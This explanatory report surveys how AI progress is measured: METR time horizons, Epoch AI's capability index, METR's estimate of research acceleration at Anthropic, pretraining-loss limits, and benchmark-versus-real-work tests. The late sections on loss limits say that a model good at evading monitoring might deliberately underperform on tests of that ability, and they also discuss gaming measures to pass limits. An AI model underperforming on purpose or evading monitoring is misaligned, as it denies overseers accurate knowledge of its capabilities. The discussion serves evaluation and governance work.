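80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

### What a 12-hour horizon means

In early 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Putting both numbers into the second formula gives a β of about 0.59. Each doubling of a task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by about 0.41, which cuts the odds by about a third.

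The formula gives Opus 4.6 a 66% chance of success on a four-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. Because the chance falls slowly as tasks get longer, the 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. Someone who could tolerate failure half the time might give Opus 4.6 a 12-hour task, but someone who needed it to succeed four times out of five would have to keep to tasks of little more than an hour. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, but METR doesn't report that figure for any system because measuring it properly would require many more very short tasks.

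A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person. METR rejects the common reading that it means an AI can work alone for 12 hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. An agent that ran for three days without finishing a one-hour task would get no credit for that time.

METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. For METR, a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

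The people METR times are also new to the project. An employee who already knew the code might finish a contractor's 12-hour task in an afternoon, so METR suggests reading the horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to other work. METR found that horizons grew similarly in several other fields but had very different lengths. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) points out that horizons measured on work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart.

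A 50% horizon could mean that a system succeeds on half its attempts at every task of that length, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. Actual results fall between these two extremes. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent. Tasks of the same length evidently differ in ways that strongly affect whether an AI succeeds. Trying a system once on a particular two-hour job is therefore a better guide to whether it can do that job than its horizon is.

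### From four minutes to a working week

The first chart, in March 2025, showed that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's estimates on the new suite.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
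|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

With the new tasks, the measured doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, a natural result of choosing tasks without a rigid rule. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at seven months, but only because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the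 earliest models.

In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The chart then did not change for six months, a period that included the release of GPT-6 Astra.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and some that require judgment, on which models still did worse than people. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including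 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if they doubled every seven months.

### Near the top of the suite

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a system succeeds half the time to estimate that length. The old suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few longer than eight. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because very few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability.

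With so few hard tasks to constrain the curve, the horizon depends heavily on how one does the analysis. Barry tried a series of reasonable changes to see how much each would matter for recent models. For Opus 4.6 they work out roughly as follows:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
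| Correct for errors in the human times | about 8 hours, but very uncertain |
| Use a different shape of curve | as low as 8 hours |
| Leave out the tasks anyone can look up | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the third row, giving the model a perfect record on short tasks, which is better than it really did, oddly lowers its horizon by a quarter. The formula allows only two numbers per system, so it can fit a few failures on very easy tasks only with a shallow curve. A shallow curve is still fairly high at 12 hours, so the failures raise the 50% horizon. Removing them makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon to over two hours. Because the curve is so inflexible, getting better at very hard tasks can also lower a system's 80% horizon, as METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations. METR wrote that a more flexible curve would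 be better, and that it had kept the simple one partly so that people could understand it.

The last row shows how much a few tasks can matter. About 15% of the suite is public, including five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of these, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Training on the test could explain the jump, though Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at this sort of optimization problem in general. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than all the choices made in the analysis.

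The suite had few tasks of some lengths even before models reached the top of it. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that most of the progress in 2025 was on tasks of one to four hours, and METR then had only 14 of these. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, yet had a horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of the six between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. The topics of the tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. It might even do so unintentionally, since developers want their models to be good at cybersecurity anyway.

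### What it costs to time people

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR said in early 2026 that it had to do. But the method requires people to do the tasks first. If four people each attempted 30 tasks that take a working week, they would need 4,800 hours in total, more than two years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, this skilled labor would cost $480,000. The same number of attempts at ten-minute tasks would take 20 hours. The long tasks would probably cost even more than this estimate, because someone who fails at the end of the week must still be paid, but their attempt provides no time to average.

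METR therefore often asks an expert to estimate how long a task would take. It had valid measured times for 71% of its 228 tasks, but for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. At the top of the range, where the leading models are, the horizon mostly compares AI with experts' estimates of what people could do. For some of these tasks, nobody has shown that a person can finish them.

Estimates are also less precise than measured times. On tasks with both, Barry found that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Single timed attempts were only a little better, with 80% within a factor of three. The big advantage of timing people is that attempts can be averaged. By Barry's figures, the mean of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time. The comparison may also make the estimates look more accurate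 than they are, since it can include only tasks that somebody finished.

Errors in estimating the length of the longest tasks don't cancel out. If 20 tasks all take ten hours and experts misjudge them at random, the ones they put at 30 hours will be overestimates, and a model that solves those will seem to have a longer horizon than it has. Barry's rough correction for this lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

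Ignoring failures has the opposite effect. If one person finishes a task in six hours and two others give up after ten, METR records six hours, although most people evidently need longer. The LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. That may be too much, because people sometimes give up for reasons unrelated to the task's length. This correction is about as large as Barry's but in the opposite direction, so the two may roughly cancel out. But most of the other changes Barry tried also lower the 50% horizons of recent models, which is some reason to suspect that METR's published figures for them are too high.

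### Equal multiples that are not equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from three minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two rises represent equal increases in difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and first estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI systems had solved it. They then fitted a curve relating difficulty to human time, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier on average.

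Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that could do a typical 3-minute task could nearly do a typical 30-minute one, so going from 3 to 30 minutes required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than the simple curves did.

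This mainly affects the older part of the chart. The estimates that changed most were for GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, as a number with no unit. After they rescaled these numbers to fit METR's scale, the numbers matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from their own improved method did. METR's chart may therefore show ability better than it shows task length, which would make its labels in minutes and hours slightly misleading.

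A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* objected to the labels for another reason. On METR's tasks, o3 scored about 66%, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. METR's figures at the time gave Opus 4.5 twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3, but a skeptic could describe the same year as a gain of nine points. The post had suggested that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's logistic formula. A METR employee, speaking personally, had replied that many other curves produce it too. The employee attributed the trend to the tasks being spread fairly evenly over the logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rising at a fairly steady rate.

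That reply shows that the statistics are sound, but it partly confirms the commenter's point that exponential growth comes from converting scores into hours. The conversion is worth making because hours of human work, unlike benchmark points, matter outside the test. The results in hours support the claim that the length of software tasks AI can do has been growing exponentially, but not that AI has become exponentially more able; few programmers, for example, would have called Opus 4.5 twice as good as GPT-5.

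Even the narrower claim requires that human time predict what AI finds hard. It does on METR's software tasks, but the correlation was low when METR tried the method on tasks that involve understanding videos. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles, treats each horizon as a summary of one benchmark that depends on the benchmark's tasks and human baseline. Horizons don't explain why AI fails at longer tasks.

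The relationship may not hold for tasks of a week or more. Some 40-hour tasks may be little more than ten four-hour tasks in a row, while others may depend on an early decision that proves wrong days later. If METR's long tasks are mostly the first kind, difficulty could level off again, as it does between two and 30 minutes, and a small improvement in AI would raise the horizon from one week to several. If they are mostly the second kind, the horizon could stall while AI kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever someone adds longer tasks, because the horizon chart alone wouldn't reveal either problem. This check is more important for the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November than it was for the earlier figures.

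### The trend and where it leads

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

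An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its best engineers. Their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for an average contractor, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this because METR hadn't released the necessary data.

Forecasting from the trend is harder. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, already somewhat more than the long-run trend implied. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too low. Jonas Moss shows in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that four reasonable models of growth fit METR's past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Even if the doubling time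 is steady, the forecast depends heavily on its length. If the horizon were one 40-hour working week in November 2026, doubling every seven months would raise it to a little over three working weeks a year later, and doubling every 3.6 months would raise it to ten.

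## Capability indices and pretraining loss as measures of overall progress

METR's task suite had too few hard tasks to measure the best models of 2026, and most benchmarks eventually become too easy in the same way. Tracking progress over many years therefore requires linking old benchmarks to new ones, although few models have been tested on both. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, is also a single number but requires no benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using it to set limits on AI development.

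### Joining tests that share only a few models

The ECI uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model *m* has an ability, C. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A logistic function links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the expected score changes as ability moves above or below that point. By Epoch AI's estimates, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope (0.21 against 0.08). So a model needs to gain about 13 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

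METR fits nearly the same curve for time horizons, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes people, whereas Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well models do on it.

Suppose there are two models, Old and New, and two benchmarks, Easy and Hard. Old scores 50% on Easy and never takes Hard. New scores 88% on Easy and 27% on Hard. The scores don't fix the scale's zero or unit, so we can set Old's capability at 130 and New's at 150. Old scored 50% on Easy, so Easy's difficulty is also 130. In the formula, a score of 88% means that α(C − D) equals 2. New is 20 points above Easy, so Easy's slope, α, is 0.1. If Hard has the same slope, New's score of 27% puts Hard's difficulty ten points above New's capability, at 160. The formula then predicts that Old would score about 5% on Hard.

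A third model that skips Easy and scores 73% on Hard would get an ability of 170. It has no test in common with Old, so the 40-point gap between them can be calculated only because New took both tests. The gap also depends on Hard's slope, which can't be estimated from one model's score. If the slope were 0.2 instead of 0.1, Hard would be at 155 and the third model at 160. The same test results would then imply half as much progress from New to the third model.

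Real data constrain the slopes much better because each benchmark has scores from many models. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about ability. The calculation doesn't use release dates, companies or computing power, so it doesn't build in an upward trend.

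### What the index leaves open

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its capability index. It calls the scale arbitrary and notes that it has no maximum. A score of zero has no special meaning, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The choice of benchmarks determines what an index measures. A model that excels in one specialty may get a low score if most of the benchmarks test something else. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a speed-up in the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index built only from mathematics tests, and another built only from WeirdML. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in the first three and no sign of one in WeirdML. On WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training.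 WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the suspected speed-up, so the analysis could have missed one. But the three measures that did speed up draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and an index built from other kinds of work might have risen more slowly.

Using one number also assumes that benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* disputes this because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. It adds human test-takers to the data and gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. This makes the doubt about a single general intelligence testable. If four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one, the single number would be leaving out real differences.

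A claim that progress has doubled in speed also requires a scale with equal intervals. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists for AI, because every available measure is related to capability but not identical to it.

The ECI does define equal steps. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, ten more points of ability always multiply the odds of success by about 2.7. But this comes from the choice of formula rather than from the data. Suppose we replace every ability C with X = e^(C/10) and every difficulty D with Y = e^(D/10). For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the expected score becomes

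X / (X + Y)

Other slopes only add an exponent. Every predicted score stays the same, so test results can't be used to choose between the two scales. Yet if a developer's models gain a steady 15 points a year on the ECI, its X multiplies by about 4.5 every year, so progress that is constant on the ECI appears on X as gains that are far larger each year.

This problem affects sudden changes of speed less. Converting from one scale to the other stretches the progress made in the weeks just before and just after a change by nearly the same factor, because the models in those weeks have similar abilities. If the speed of progress doubles overnight on the ECI, it also doubles overnight on the scale of X. This does not hold for averages over a year or more, because the later models are far more capable than the earlier ones. But developers release only a few major models a year, so in practice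 researchers have to use the averages.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, lists detecting a rapid acceleration in AI progress among its uses. Such an acceleration matters because AI might speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. METR looked for this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

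METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

That range is a judgment based on all the evidence. The main calculation behind it used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for the scatter of the data around the trend under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

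Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

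Outsiders can check little of this. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that it had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore can't check the evidence or see the alternatives that METR considered and rejected. METR's access still makes its judgment better informed than any an outsider could form from public scores, but it isn't a measurement that others can repeat.

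### A steeper climb, or a jump and a milder one

The result also depends on the shape of the line fitted to the data, and in a short series a single model near the end can change it a lot. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model larger than its Opus models, in April 2026, it estimated the change in its own trend. If the faster trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it started one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

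*dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) redraws METR's chart without its trend lines and proposes another reading, in which a substantial one-off jump with Mythos was followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect research at Anthropic raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay accepts that METR's analysis rules out a jump without faster growth afterwards, and thinks progress is probably about twice as fast now but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

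Anthropic's own figures are evidence for a jump. They put Mythos Preview almost six points above the old trend, but Opus 4.7, which came out shortly afterward, only about one point above it. The main difficulty is METR's finding about computing power, since a jump would be easy to explain if Anthropic had used much more of it for Mythos. But METR's statement might mean only that computing power hadn't been *growing* faster than before, which is how dprkay came to read it.

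The two shapes are hard to tell apart after one year and easier later. Suppose the old trend was, in round numbers, 15 points a year. Doubling that rate would add 30 points in the first year, and so would a jump of six points followed by growth of 24 points a year. After three years, the first path would have gained 90 points and the second 78.

People also disagree about the cause. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but that Anthropic's had no similar speed-up until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as they did before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore have come from the same advance in training,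 reaching the company a year or so later. That advance is large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded.

Epoch AI's April analysis shows that a break of this kind has happened before. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and compared how well they predicted the next six months. For the three measures that sped up, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them and growth two to three times as fast afterwards. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI didn't settle on a precise growth rate. Few people would attribute the 2024 break to AI research assistants, which were much weaker then.

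The cause of the speed-up matters more for forecasting than whether the factor is 1.6 or 2. A company can adopt a new training method only once, after which growth might continue at the new rate. If AI assistance caused most of the speed-up, each better model should speed up work on the next. METR had seen evidence for its 80% guess that nostalgebraist had not seen, but Anthropic redacted so much of it that readers can't tell from the public scores which of them is right.

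### How well a model predicts text

Most of a language model's basic knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. To measure pretraining loss, a developer gives the model text that was kept out of training and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over all those tokens, where *p* is that probability, so a lower loss means better predictions. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", that token has a loss of 0.11. With a probability of 0.5, its loss would be 0.69.

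Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that pretraining is the process most worth tracking, and he regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, because a code can use few bits for tokens that the model expects. A model can't keep getting better at prediction by memorizing common phrases. To predict the last line of a proof or the next move in an argument, it has to learn something about mathematics or about the people arguing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the connection between compression and intelligence in *Compression Represents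 Intelligence Linearly* and found that models' average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as their compression improved.

OpenAI published its own losses with the essay. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be, and says that developers may not be testing for them today. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass the first until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

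Pretraining loss is useful for measuring overall progress because it has no test questions to saturate and doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which dangerous ability to test for. But a loss of 0.70 doesn't show what a model can do. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### The same loss, very different models

The largest weakness of pretraining loss as a measure is that it can miss big gains in ability, as OpenAI's own curve shows. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Within that period, METR's estimated time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5. The loss then fell steeply in 2026. Some of this pattern may come from the measurement, because OpenAI had little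 held-out text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artifact. But a small error in the curve would not explain such a large gain in ability at almost the same loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4, 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to it as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. His examples compare loss with scores on Anthropic's index:

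| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3 on the index. If the index is right, ranking the models by loss would put GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order.

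One comparison in the table supports using loss. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. Loss seems to work fairly well for comparing models with similar later training, which is also the case where the theory about compression gives a reason to expect it to work.

### Why one company's 0.8 is not another's

Kaplan compares only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves, because each company measures loss on its own code. The same model will get a lower loss on repetitive code than on code that is harder to predict.

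Loss per token also depends on the size of the tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If the first divides the sentence into 10 tokens and the second into 15, their average losses are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second appears much closer to any fixed limit.

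The slopes have the same problem. If both models improve until the total is 9, the first model's loss falls by 0.3 and the second's by 0.2. Both have improved by 25%, so comparing percentages would be fairer in this case. A better solution is to test every model on the same unpublished text and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could make such a test fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

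### When the measure becomes a limit

There has been little reason to doubt pretraining loss until now because developers measured it for their own use, and a researcher choosing between two designs gains nothing from a misleading number. A limit on how low loss may go would give developers close to it a reason to make their models look worse at prediction than they are. This would be the opposite of the usual case of Goodhart's law, in which developers try to make benchmark scores look high.

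Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a company that builds a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Because the model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, which passes any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but others would be subtler. Kaplan says changes to the training setup or the test format can also change the measured loss. What counts as cheating may sometimes be unclear. A company might have good technical reasons to train its models on something other than predicting the next token, which could raise the measured loss without making the models less capable.

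An honest developer could also respond to a limit on pretraining loss by working harder on reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than continuing to improve pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) uses models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress such a limit would allow. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a limit on loss would cut the speed of progress by about half. Under a real limit the cut could be smaller, because developers would have much more reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

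Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If a company later broke the limit, or the limit ended, its models could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit, because a delay is useful even if some progress comes later, but they would prefer one that also restricts research on pretraining methods.

A threshold can affect both a measure and how a company reports it. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that a figure above two was plausible.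 METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

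Kaplan proposes tracking models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than relying on loss alone. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers and work with outside evaluators who audit the developers. These measures cover reinforcement learning and relate more directly to the purpose of a limit, which is to keep people in control of systems that could improve themselves. Pachocki's proposal also allows measurements besides perplexity, so the two disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about what to measure.

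Kaplan's measures would be harder to use as limits, though. A developer can hold back a model's performance on capability tests more easily than it can disguise the loss on a shared text. A model that is good at evading monitoring might also deliberately do worse when tested on that ability. METR spent eleven weeks trying to estimate the speed-up in research at one company, with access to internal data. A limit based on that speed-up would have to specify what a company should do when the best estimate is 2 and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3.

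## Success on benchmarks compared with success at real work

Time horizons and capability indices summarize benchmark results, so they are only as good a guide to real work as the benchmarks are. By late 2026 they could be compared with other evidence from freelance projects, OpenAI's records of what its researchers hand over to AI agents, and a San Francisco shop managed by an AI.

### Why benchmarks favor tidy tasks

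To compare thirty models, an evaluator has to give each one the same task from the same starting point and score all thirty results at a reasonable cost. This favors tasks that fit in a folder of files and produce something a program or an expert can check. Fixing a software bug is ideal, since the evaluator can keep a copy of the faulty code and write tests that show whether a repair works.

Suppose a manager asks an employee to find out why customers are leaving. She hasn't decided whether she wants an explanation or a plan. He knows that April's figures are wrong because the billing system failed that month, but nobody has written this down. He needs data from a colleague who is busy and has no particular reason to help. If he recommends a lower price, nobody will know for a year whether it kept customers. An evaluator could turn this into a benchmark task by stating the question, cleaning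 the data, leaving out the colleague and writing a model answer. A system could do that task perfectly and still be unable to do the employee's job.

Benchmarks have what the technology writer Ramez Naam calls a selection bias toward clear-cut tasks. Training has a similar bias because, as Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. AI systems are therefore likely to be best at the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

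### Two tests built from paid work

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals compare a piece of work by an AI with one by another professional and choose the better one. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives the example of investment bankers comparing two overviews of competitors in parcel delivery. OpenAI averages the AI's win rate across the occupations. When GDPval launched in September 2025, CoinGeek reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had won or tied 47% of comparisons on 220 tasks, and GPT-5 had won or tied 38.8%.

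The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from whole freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the 240 projects at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. They were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

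When the index launched in late 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, according to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 got 8.3% and GPT-5.5 got 6.3%.

At about the same time in 2025, AI matched or beat professionals on nearly half the tasks in GDPval and one in forty in RLI. The scoring rules don't explain much of this gap, since both tests compare AI with a professional and both figures count a draw as a success. The tasks differ much more than the scoring rules do. A GDPval task typically ends in a document, which language models are good at producing, while many RLI projects end in a three-dimensional model, a video or a soundtrack.

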